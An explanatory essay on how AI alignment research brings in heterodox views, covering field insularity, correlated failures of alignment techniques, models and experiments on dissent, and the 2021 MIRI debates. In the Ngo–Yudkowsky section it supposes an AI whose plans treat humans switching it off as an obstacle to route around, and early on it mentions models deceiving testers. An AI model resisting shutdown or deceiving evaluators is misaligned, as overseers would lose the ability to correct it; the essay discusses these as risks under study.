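# Deliberate Practices for Bringing Heterodox Views into AI Alignment Research

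## Heterodox views in alignment research and how to judge whether they had an effect

AI alignment is the study of how to make highly capable AI systems act in ways people would accept, including in conditions nobody has tested. It is the technical core of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI through engineering, company procedure and regulation. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws this distinction and notes that alignment researchers have to show that something will not happen, such as a model deceiving its testers, but cannot let a catastrophe occur in order to study it. They therefore have little direct evidence, and much of their work relies on assumptions about what future systems will be like.

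A heterodox view, correct or not, is one that conflicts with an assumption most researchers in a community share. Some researchers and funders in alignment have sought out people who hold such views. Alignment researchers have debated these people in public, bet against them, run joint studies with them and paid them for criticism. It is much easier to establish that these exercises took place than to establish whether they changed what anyone believed or worked on.

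### A small field with common roots

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) some 25 years ago and whose writings drew many of today's prominent researchers into the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much of the early case for doing the research before superhuman AI exists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts how machine-learning researchers recast some of the field's worries as engineering problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now do a large part of the research, and non-profits do much of the rest.

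The non-profits draw heavily on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it announced its new name, it took credit for having "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 onward (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Transformer counts more than $205 million in Coefficient Giving grants for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain from criticising the funder's circle. The field is growing but still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

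Much of the discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, newcomers must earn the trust of existing members; a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

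Training also passes on assumptions. The alignment company Conjecture observed in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that almost every programme for new conceptual researchers relied on mentorship by current ones, so students absorbed their mentors' way of seeing the problem along with the skills to work on it. Conjecture was launching a rival programme at the time and had an interest in the diagnosis, but the mechanism is plausible in any apprenticeship.

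*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the outcome as a single "epistemic community" held together by web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A prize competition that a community runs to find critics may therefore also help it recruit and keep members.

None of this proves that alignment researchers think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with experts in the field, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected. A close community also has advantages. People who share a vocabulary can work without repeatedly reopening first principles, and they can read each other's drafts in days, while a conference takes months. But such a community tends to lack a routine for having outsiders check its results. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations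 at some length, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a small pilot with one coder, and the confidence interval runs up to 28%, but the result is hard to reconcile with a field where outside checking is normal.

### How agendas that look independent can fail together

A research agenda is a sustained programme of work based on stated assumptions about what the alignment problem is and how to solve it. The field has many agendas, and a common hope is to combine the techniques they produce so that when one fails another holds, which engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses a small calculation to show that this depends on how independently the techniques fail. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster.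 Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent. If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance is one in ten, the same as with only one of them.

Real cases lie somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated failures, and they may be close to the correlated end. If each of the ten techniques still fails one time in ten, but half of this risk comes from one assumption they all share, there is a 0.05 probability that the assumption is false and all ten fail at once. If the assumption is true, the chance of ten separate failures is negligible. The total probability that all ten fail is therefore about 0.05, which is five hundred million times the figure for independent failures. An eleventh technique built on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

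One assumption of this kind is that checking a piece of work is substantially easier than producing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, depends on this because raters have to recognise good answers that they could not have written. The same assumption underlies the variant in which another AI does the rating, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. These are four of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examined. If judging superhuman work turned out to be about as hard as doing it, all four could fail together, even though they look like separate ideas.

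The other three techniques do not depend on the assumption, but companies have a reason to avoid two of them, which would be costly or yield less capable systems. Dung and Mai assessed each technique by reasoning, without data on how often the techniques fail together, and they call their analysis exploratory. Even so, an agenda that is less likely to succeed on its own can be the better one to fund if it would fail under different conditions from the others.

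By the same reasoning, heterodox views can be worth hearing even if they are probably wrong. Researchers on ten agendas can criticise the details of one another's work for years without questioning an assumption they all share, and the person most likely to test that assumption is someone who doubts it. Most such doubters may well be wrong, and a shared assumption does no damage if it is true. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have used formal models and experiments to study how much dissent, and what kind, is useful to a group.

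### Heterodox inside, ordinary outside

Whether a view is heterodox depends on the community. Among alignment researchers, a 10% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is unremarkable and much higher estimates are common, so a colleague who puts it at one in a thousand is a dissenter. Many in the wider AI research community hold similar views to that colleague. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, gathered in the summer of 2024, from researchers who had published AI papers. Asked what worried them most, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. About 87% thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

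Outside opinion is more mixed than those figures suggest. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% on most versions of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, since a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or unemployment. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the earlier survey, by asking researchers for such probabilities, treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. A weakness of their own survey is that under 8% of the people they invited completed it. Both surveys also predate a great deal of AI progress.

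More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts from inside and outside the safety community in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 10% or more if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophic" was a lower bar than extinction and could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

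When alignment researchers bring in "someone who disagrees", that person's view may be routine among other researchers nearby. A university researcher can easily find colleagues who think AI risk is overblown, but it is harder to take that view seriously enough to find out whether it is right. Alignment can also look heterodox to other researchers. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded it as "very fringe".

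### Four levels of effect

Suppose a sceptic and an alignment researcher argue for a day and publish the result. The exchange might have had several different effects, and each would need a different kind of evidence to establish.

| Level | What has happened | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded | The two sides have put their disagreement where others can read it | A transcript or published exchange |
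| 2. Understood | Each side can state the other's view correctly | A summary that the opponents accept as their own position |
| 3. Belief changes | Someone now finds a claim more or less probable than before | Forecasts by the same people, before and after |
| 4. Research or funding changes | Someone does or pays for different work | A project started, stopped or funded, with some reason to think it would not have happened anyway |

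An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, such as moving from 40% to 60% on a stated question. Finding a conversation thought-provoking doesn't count. People don't always go through the levels in order. A funder who still expects a heterodox project to fail may fund it as insurance, which reaches the fourth level and skips the third. An audience can shift its forecasts after a good speech without being able to reconstruct the argument. The fourth level is the easiest to claim falsely, because projects start and stop all the time and some will always happen to do so shortly after a debate.

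Many reports that an exercise changed minds are based on participants saying so afterwards, which is weak evidence. People reconstruct their earlier opinions from memory, and in a community that admires changing one's mind, they can easily earn some credit by saying they did.

Asking people the same question before and after they hear a view is better evidence of its effect, but it is still inconclusive. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.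 The respondents had chosen to attend, however, and gave their second answer just after hearing the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that they may have felt pressure to give higher numbers. Without a comparison group or a later poll, it is unclear whether the talk changed their views lastingly or only affected their answers that evening.

Two details of the Harvard poll matter for judging exercises among researchers. Confidence rose even among people whose estimates had not changed, and someone who leaves a debate surer of an old opinion might sincerely report that it had a great effect. The more people had already heard about the topic, the less likely they were to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little raised theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but they resemble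 the participants in most of the alignment field's own exercises far more than the newcomers do.

An exercise can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's mind. Two people who disagree about whether AI will end in catastrophe may discover, after some hours, that they agree on most steps of the argument but disagree about whether humans will be able to judge the work of superhuman systems. That question is a crux for either person if settling it would change their mind about catastrophe. They can then look for evidence on it, or at least stop arguing about the rest.

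Clearing away false disagreement helps in the same way. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and may then revise. This is partly meant to remove disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently, so that the real ones are easier to see. Without the written reasons, readers could have misread the ratings on one item. Experts rated the severity of risks to the welfare of AI systems on a scale that had no category for harm to an AI, and several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than any judgement of the risk's importance.

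Alignment researchers and their funders have tried several practices for bringing in heterodox views. In recorded debates, opponents argue at length and publish the exchange; the best known are the conversations that MIRI staff held in 2021. In a bet, two people stake money on a claim that events will settle. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose questions or tests together that are meant to separate their views. Funders have offered prizes for critiques of their own thinking. Organisations have commissioned criticism of their research programmes or assigned people to find flaws in them, which is called red-teaming an agenda (as distinct from red-teaming an AI model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses). Other critics have offered criticism without being asked. Fellowships and incubators have recruited people from other disciplines, hoping they would start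 from different assumptions. Researchers have also written accounts of how they changed their minds, sometimes for reasons unrelated to any organised exercise.

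## What models and experiments say about dissent in research groups

In mathematical models where researchers choose between rival methods, a dissenter helps the community by trying methods the others have given up on. In psychologists' experiments with small groups, the benefit is that a dissenter makes the others think. A community could get one benefit without the other, so the two lines of work should be treated separately.

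### When some researchers should back the worse bet

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a moment in 1787 when the evidence slightly favours the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. That theory has a probability of 0.51, and Lavoisier's new chemistry has 0.49. Lavoisier then does an experiment that swaps the two probabilities. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, they all change sides as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has behaved rationally, but nobody directing the whole field would have wanted them all on one theory when the probabilities were so close.

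Kitcher worked out the argument in detail for methods. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule, and they can study it with X-rays or build models and guess. Any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Kitcher supposed that a method with n people on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the limit this probability approaches as more people join and k measures how quickly it rises. He also assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods never both succeed.

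Say there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1, so that each new person closes about a tenth of the gap between a method's current chance and its ceiling. If all 100 use X-rays, the community succeeds with probability 0.60. Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on the better method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the size of the workforce. Here that is about 53, and with the other 47 building models, the community's chance of success rises to 0.89. The split helps because the hundredth person on X-rays would add almost nothing, while the first few on model-building add a lot. But if the field is very small, say five chemists with the same p and k, all of them should use X-rays.

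Chemists who care only about being right will not divide themselves this way, since each does better with X-rays. Kitcher's solution relies on their desire for personal recognition. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of it, a crowded method becomes less attractive. With the numbers above, chemists seeking the prize end up split 68 to 32, and the community's chance of finding the structure is still about 0.89.

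This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people to produce anything. Nobody gains by being the first to switch, so the prize-seekers may all stay where they are. Kitcher suggested that a laboratory head could solve this by moving a whole team at once. Career incentives can also cause the crowding. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers who commit permanently to one of two risky fields. When information about the fields arrives as bad news, they all choose the same one.

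Choosing between theories is riskier than choosing between methods, because work on a false theory may be wasted. Kitcher took two theories, one of which is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Putting everyone on the favourite gains u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. Giving both a fair trial gains a smaller amount, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its known problems and the false one does not; otherwise it gains nothing. If a true theory that gets a fair trial succeeds with probability p, splitting the community is better when

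p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁, splitting is worthwhile only if the favourite is less than 62.5% likely to be true. A funder who is 90% sure of an assumption therefore can't use this formula to justify splitting. But the formula values every split alike, and supporting a few dissenters diverts much less than half the workforce. Kitcher's historical examples are of small minorities. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Kitcher thought geology was better off with him, even if his choice was unreasonable at the time.

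### How a community can drop the better method

Kitcher's chemists know the odds of each method. Real researchers have to learn the odds by trying the methods, and what they learn depends on what they try. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in simulations that he published in 2007 and extended in 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the set-up with doctors choosing between two drugs:

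1. Each doctor can use an old drug, known to work half the time, or a new one whose success rate is uncertain.
2. In every round, each doctor gives the drug that currently looks better to a fixed number of patients.
3. Each doctor sees these results and those of the colleagues he or she is linked to.
4. All of them update their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and choose again.

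Doctors learn nothing about the new drug by using the old one. If they all go back to the old drug, they stop getting evidence about the new one and the mistake becomes permanent.

Zollman had in mind the history of research on ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his staining method showed them poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and did not seriously reconsider it until the late 1970s. The idea was right, and two of the people who revived it won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

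Suppose the new drug works 55% of the time and the old drug works 50% of the time. A doctor starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible success rate for the new drug as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the doctor's estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the first ten patients produce 3 successes, the estimate falls to 4/12, or 33%, and the doctor drops the new drug. So does every colleague who started with the same prior and saw the same results. Four or fewer successes in ten trials are enough to push the estimate below 50%, and this will happen 26% of the time.

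Suppose ten doctors each try the new drug on ten patients in the first round. Their chance of giving up on it depends on whose results they see.

| Each doctor sees | Chance that a given doctor drops the drug | Chance that all ten drop it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Only his or her own results | 26% | Less than 1 in 500,000 |
| Also the results of two neighbours in a ring | 23% | Under 1.5% |
| Everyone's results | 13% | 13% |

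Sharing all results makes each doctor less likely to go wrong, because 100 trials are misleading less often than ten. But when the shared results are misleading, all the doctors go wrong together. For a whole ring of doctors to give up on the better drug, at least three with no patients in common would have to be unlucky separately, which has a probability of about 0.23³, or 1%. Otherwise at least one doctor keeps using it, and the neighbours, then their neighbours, can switch back after seeing later results. Complete isolation doesn't work either, because at least a quarter of the doctors would use the worse drug permanently.

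Stubborn members protect the group in another way. A doctor who is as confident in the new drug as if it had already worked on 60 patients out of 100 would lower her estimate only to 63/110, or 57%, after the same 3 successes in 10. She keeps using the drug, so her colleagues keep getting data. But she is just as hard to persuade when she is wrong. If the drug worked only 45% of the time, she would need to see results from about 200 more patients before giving it up.

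Zollman found that the two protections do not combine well. When his simulated researchers were both stubborn and thinly connected, their groups often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams in general, arguing that many things known to improve a team's solutions, including members' inertia and miscommunication, work by keeping the solutions varied for longer.

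### How far the result holds

In Zollman's original simulations, the better method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the known one 50%. Rosenstock and her co-authors re-ran the model with many other values. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of a thinly connected ring over a fully connected group was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Smaller batches of data increased the advantage, which is why the doctors above, with ten patients each, are so easily misled. With 1,000 patients each, a single doctor's first results would push the estimate below 50% less than one time in a thousand.

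Larger groups also had less to gain from keeping people apart. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method every time but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time and took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but over most of the values they tried, cutting links slowed learning with no benefit. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) used a different kind of model, in which scientists search a landscape of possible approaches, and also found that diversity helped only when the problem was hard enough.

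Alignment research is a small, closely linked field with little direct evidence, so it probably belongs on the hard side. But the model also assumes that researchers can tell success from failure. If an alignment method looks fine in tests and might fail only on a much more capable system, more testing may not correct a wrong belief about it, however the researchers are connected.

Even where the effect is real, Rosenstock and her co-authors thought hiding data was an odd response to a shortage of data. They preferred having members keep investigating both theories, or requiring more evidence before dropping one. On that advice, a community should let dissenters see all the data and make sure that some of them can continue their own work.

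### Held views and assigned ones

A group with no dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues a case as a role. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 gave an official the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that the role could replace authentic dissent, in which the dissenter actually holds the view, and tested this in two experiments, both published in 2001. Nemeth describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

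In the first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions and linked by computer, and set compensation in a personal injury case. They had eight options, in steps of $75,000, from almost nothing to over $525,000. Everyone started below $150,000. Each participant then read scripted messages that appeared to come from the other three members, two of whom always agreed with her. In one condition the third agreed as well. In the other two he argued for a high award, supposedly either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both.

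Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while the devil's advocate group produced more thoughts defending the position they already held, so the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves.

The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate more closely matched to a sincere dissenter would do as well as one. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The participants then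 listed as many solutions as they could. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates, and the kind of devil's advocate made no difference.

The most surprising comparison is with the devil's advocate who already agreed with the assigned position. In both cases the group heard someone argue, in the same words, for a view she was known to hold. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to do it. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to anyone playing a role, partly because they can't persuade that person to change sides. If that is right, paying or inviting a sincere critic might also make the criticism less effective, although Nemeth did not test payment.

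The scripts keep these experiments tightly controlled but limit the conclusions they support. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions and did not check whether anyone reached a correct answer. Her magazine account gives the direction of the differences but not their size. The discussions were short, and the participants had no stake in the problems.

Later experiments used real disagreement and mostly had similar results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers who first chose between alternatives on their own and then joined groups of three. In some groups all three members had made the same choice, and in others one had chosen differently. Half of the groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the alternative they preferred. Confidence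 seemed to explain much of the difference.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) used a similar design in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* to study why groups keep putting money into a losing option. Groups that had both a real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate did this less. A formal role may therefore be useful for making a group deal with a disagreement it already has.

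Older studies found more benefit in using a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in earlier research on groups, both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan, worked better than taking an expert's advice without challenge. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups working on a loosely defined planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than those using dialectical inquiry.

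Devil's advocates have also improved decisions on problems that have a best answer. In a "hidden profile" task, each member of a team holds different facts, and the team can identify the best option only by pooling them. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the gain may shrink when the best option is better hidden.

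Most of these findings are consistent because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no challenge at all, while Nemeth mainly compared one with a sincere dissenter, so an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The remaining conflict is over Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate made people's thinking more one-sided. She measured what people thought and the others measured what they decided, so both results may be correct, but the harm is not established.

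### What the practices should show if this is right

If these findings carry over to alignment, critics who hold a heterodox view should have more effect than colleagues assigned to argue for it. That favours debates with real opponents over internal red-teaming by people who share the agenda's assumptions. It also favours adversarial collaboration, promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which both sides believe what they are defending. The advantage should appear first in the range of ideas that people consider. Nemeth's experiments do not settle whether it also changes their beliefs or their work.

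In the models, dissent also has to last long enough to produce results. A critic who wins a prize and then stops working on the question has supplied an argument that can make people think, but the doctors in Zollman's model avoid settling on the worse drug because a colleague keeps treating patients with the new one. Practices that pay for continued work, such as programmes that recruit unusual thinkers, should therefore have more chance of changing what the field works on than practices that produce only a transcript. Where an approach needs several people to get started, funding one dissenter may achieve little. Nemeth also thinks that persistence matters, but she did not vary it in either experiment, so the prediction about continued work depends mostly on the models.

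Dissenters also need a point at which they would give up. Someone who has worked on a heterodox agenda for ten years and cannot name a result that would count against it is no longer providing transient diversity. Funders could ask the researchers they support, both heterodox and mainstream, to name such a result in advance.

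## The 2021 MIRI conversations and other recorded debates

The alignment field's early model for a recorded debate was a 2008 exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from modest to overwhelming capability. Hanson expected the change to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years, partly because AIs would help build better AIs. Thousands of people followed the exchange on a blog, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

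The two also disagreed about whether one system could learn many skills. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought developers would have to train AI separately for each domain. Yudkowsky had replied that people design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many kinds of task after training on text. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 had generalised more, with a simpler design, than even he had argued in the 2008 debate, so he had been wrong too. GPT-3 had moved him further from Hanson's position, and he complained that Hanson had not changed his mind.

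### How the 2021 conversations worked

MIRI tried again in autumn 2021, this time on the messaging service Discord. MIRI's index dates the first conversation to 5 September and the last messages to late November. Yudkowsky's main opponents were Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI; Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback; and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also contributed.

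These people were all insiders who took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. Yudkowsky arguably held the heterodox view, because although he had founded the field, his opponents were all more hopeful than he was. Just before the series began, he had described the situation as "incredibly grim". He saw almost no progress on alignment and thought success would require his model of the problem to be wrong in some helpful way. Both sides believed what they were arguing, so the conversations had the sincere dissent that worked best in Nemeth's experiments.

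Soares moderated the early sessions, which ran in blocks of about 90 minutes. Between sessions he and Ngo wrote summaries in shared documents, where the others could correct them line by line. MIRI fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity, and left the rest unchanged. Rob Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* collects the logs by date. The logs began to appear in November 2021, and MIRI (2021) posted the first exchange with Christiano on 22 November. The series closed on 2 March 2022 with a public question session titled *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

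Readers can see in raw logs where an argument went wrong, but the logs are hard to follow. Yudkowsky noted afterwards that he had arrived with points to make while Ngo had arrived with questions, so he often seemed to be dodging them. He thought it would have looked better if both had stated their positions first. He also asked readers not to call any argument in the logs his main one, because he had chosen each to answer a particular person's doubts. Reading the transcripts as a statement of his overall case is therefore risky.

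### Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether useful AI has to be dangerous

Ngo and Yudkowsky mostly argued about order. Could AI help to solve the alignment problem before it became dangerous?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn roughly the full range of things people can. Yudkowsky thought that once one group could build an AGI capable of destroying the world, too many others would be able to do so within three months to two years. He thought someone would have to use an early AGI to stop them, and he called this a pivotal act. His stock example was building self-replicating microscopic machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He meant the example to show how powerful the AI would need to be, not as a plan.

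Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, using AI to do alignment research faster than humans can. He thought AI could become far better than people at understanding the world while remaining poor at pursuing goals in it. He argued that people want power partly because seeking it helped their ancestors, and that a system trained on mathematics or science would not have that history. He saw GPT-3 as mild evidence for his view, since it could do some reasoning but became incoherent over longer stretches.

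Yudkowsky's reply depended on what he called consequentialism, the search for actions that bring about a chosen outcome. A plan that works in many circumstances has to keep correcting for whatever gets in its way. Soares compared it to a laser beam that refocuses in fog and steers around mirrors. Humans trying to switch the AI off are another obstacle, and a robust plan would correct for them too unless someone had found out how to prevent that. On this view, the plan is dangerous because it is effective, whatever kind of system produced it.

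Yudkowsky and Ngo made some progress by discussing examples. Yudkowsky granted that an AI might prove theorems humans can't by memorising many shallow patterns, without any general ability to plan. He said that if a proof could save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once. But he didn't think alignment research could be done this way, because science requires hypotheses about the real world and plans for experiments. Ngo thought the difference was a matter of degree, since a system that only analyses data from a particle collider needs to understand much less about the world than a chief executive does.

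Ngo then suggested an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and doesn't try to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that if someone described the actual world to it as its hypothetical, it would produce dangerous plans without any change to its internals.

The discussion stalled when Yudkowsky tried to explain why he was so sure. He said he had failed to get the idea across to many people, and that they might need homework exercises to see it. He cited the physicist Richard Feynman's story of students who had learned the theory of polarised light but did not realise it applied to sunlight reflected off water. Ngo offered to stop objecting and try to learn. He also said Yudkowsky was trusting one big abstraction too much, as he had in his debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo might think so because he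 had not grasped the abstraction.

That answer could be correct, but it gives an opponent nothing specific to respond to, and it would be the same whether the opponent had missed a real insight or rightly rejected a bad one. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of reader's notes, describes the pair's next conversation as stuck on much the same problem. Yudkowsky defended consequentialism and recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself) as ideas that apply to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

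The written summaries worked better than the live talk. In one, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky claimed alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that he was describing the present course and had not called failure inevitable. Ngo asked whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix the summary, and Yudkowsky said yes. For that one claim, Ngo had produced a summary that Yudkowsky accepted, which is the evidence the second level of effect requires. Summarising worked less well in the other direction. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky was unsure he could do it without caricature.

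In his summary, Soares proposed a crux. AI at the time, he wrote, worked by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns. The crux was whether more of the same would be enough to save the world, or whether that would take a later kind of AI that makes much deeper plans. Soares expected the second, though GPT-3 had already surprised him. This question was clearer than the one they had started with, but nobody could settle it with the systems of 2021, and the two sides had no agreed measure of what would be "enough".

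### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

Christiano had argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows by about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. His prediction therefore implies that people would see growth far above today's rate before it reached 100% a year.

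In a gradual takeoff, as Alexander explains, researchers can test weaker systems and governments have time to react, but in a sudden one, the technical work has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer than these labels suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's basic argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would already be competing hard to improve it, leaving few easy gains that could produce a sudden jump.

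Yudkowsky replied that 95% of a technology can have much less than 95% of its effect. His example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size of the last, the reaction has grown about 22,000-fold. Someone looking only at the design would see a difference of 0.2%. If self-improving AI behaves the same way, mediocre self-improvers might appear only days or even hours before very good ones.

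Alexander wasn't persuaded by this comparison. A chain reaction dies out because it loses neutrons, but nothing forces an AI to lose the improvements it has made, so any system that can consistently improve itself is already over the threshold. OpenAI's programming model Codex was probably speeding up AI research slightly in 2021. If so, the gradual acceleration had already begun, and he thought anyone who predicted a sudden jump soon needed specific evidence for it.

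Both sides also argued about the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, who build spaceships despite a fairly small genetic difference. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology and so had left easy gains untaken, whereas AI companies will be trying to make their products useful. Yudkowsky said the example still proves that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities. Alexander concluded that the analogy should carry little weight, which was a small win for Christiano.

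On 14 September, before he and Christiano had exchanged any messages in the chat, Yudkowsky spent more than four hours posting a hostile commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano then arrived and offered to bet on what AI would be like in 2025. They talked for about two hours, mainly looking for something to bet on.

They had trouble for several reasons. Christiano wanted to measure AI by the money it earned. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep even powerful AI out of much of the economy, so he also expected modest earnings until the disaster. Christiano suggested measuring the speed of AI research, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could graph overall progress. Christiano guessed that Codex revenue would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated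 for five years or leapt ahead in two.

A forecast that allows for almost anything is hard to test. Suppose Christiano gives steady growth in Codex's revenue a 70% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 50%. An onlooker who starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right should end up 58% confident in Christiano if the growth is steady and 38% if it isn't, which is a small shift after several years of waiting. If both had said 70%, the result would not change the onlooker's confidence.

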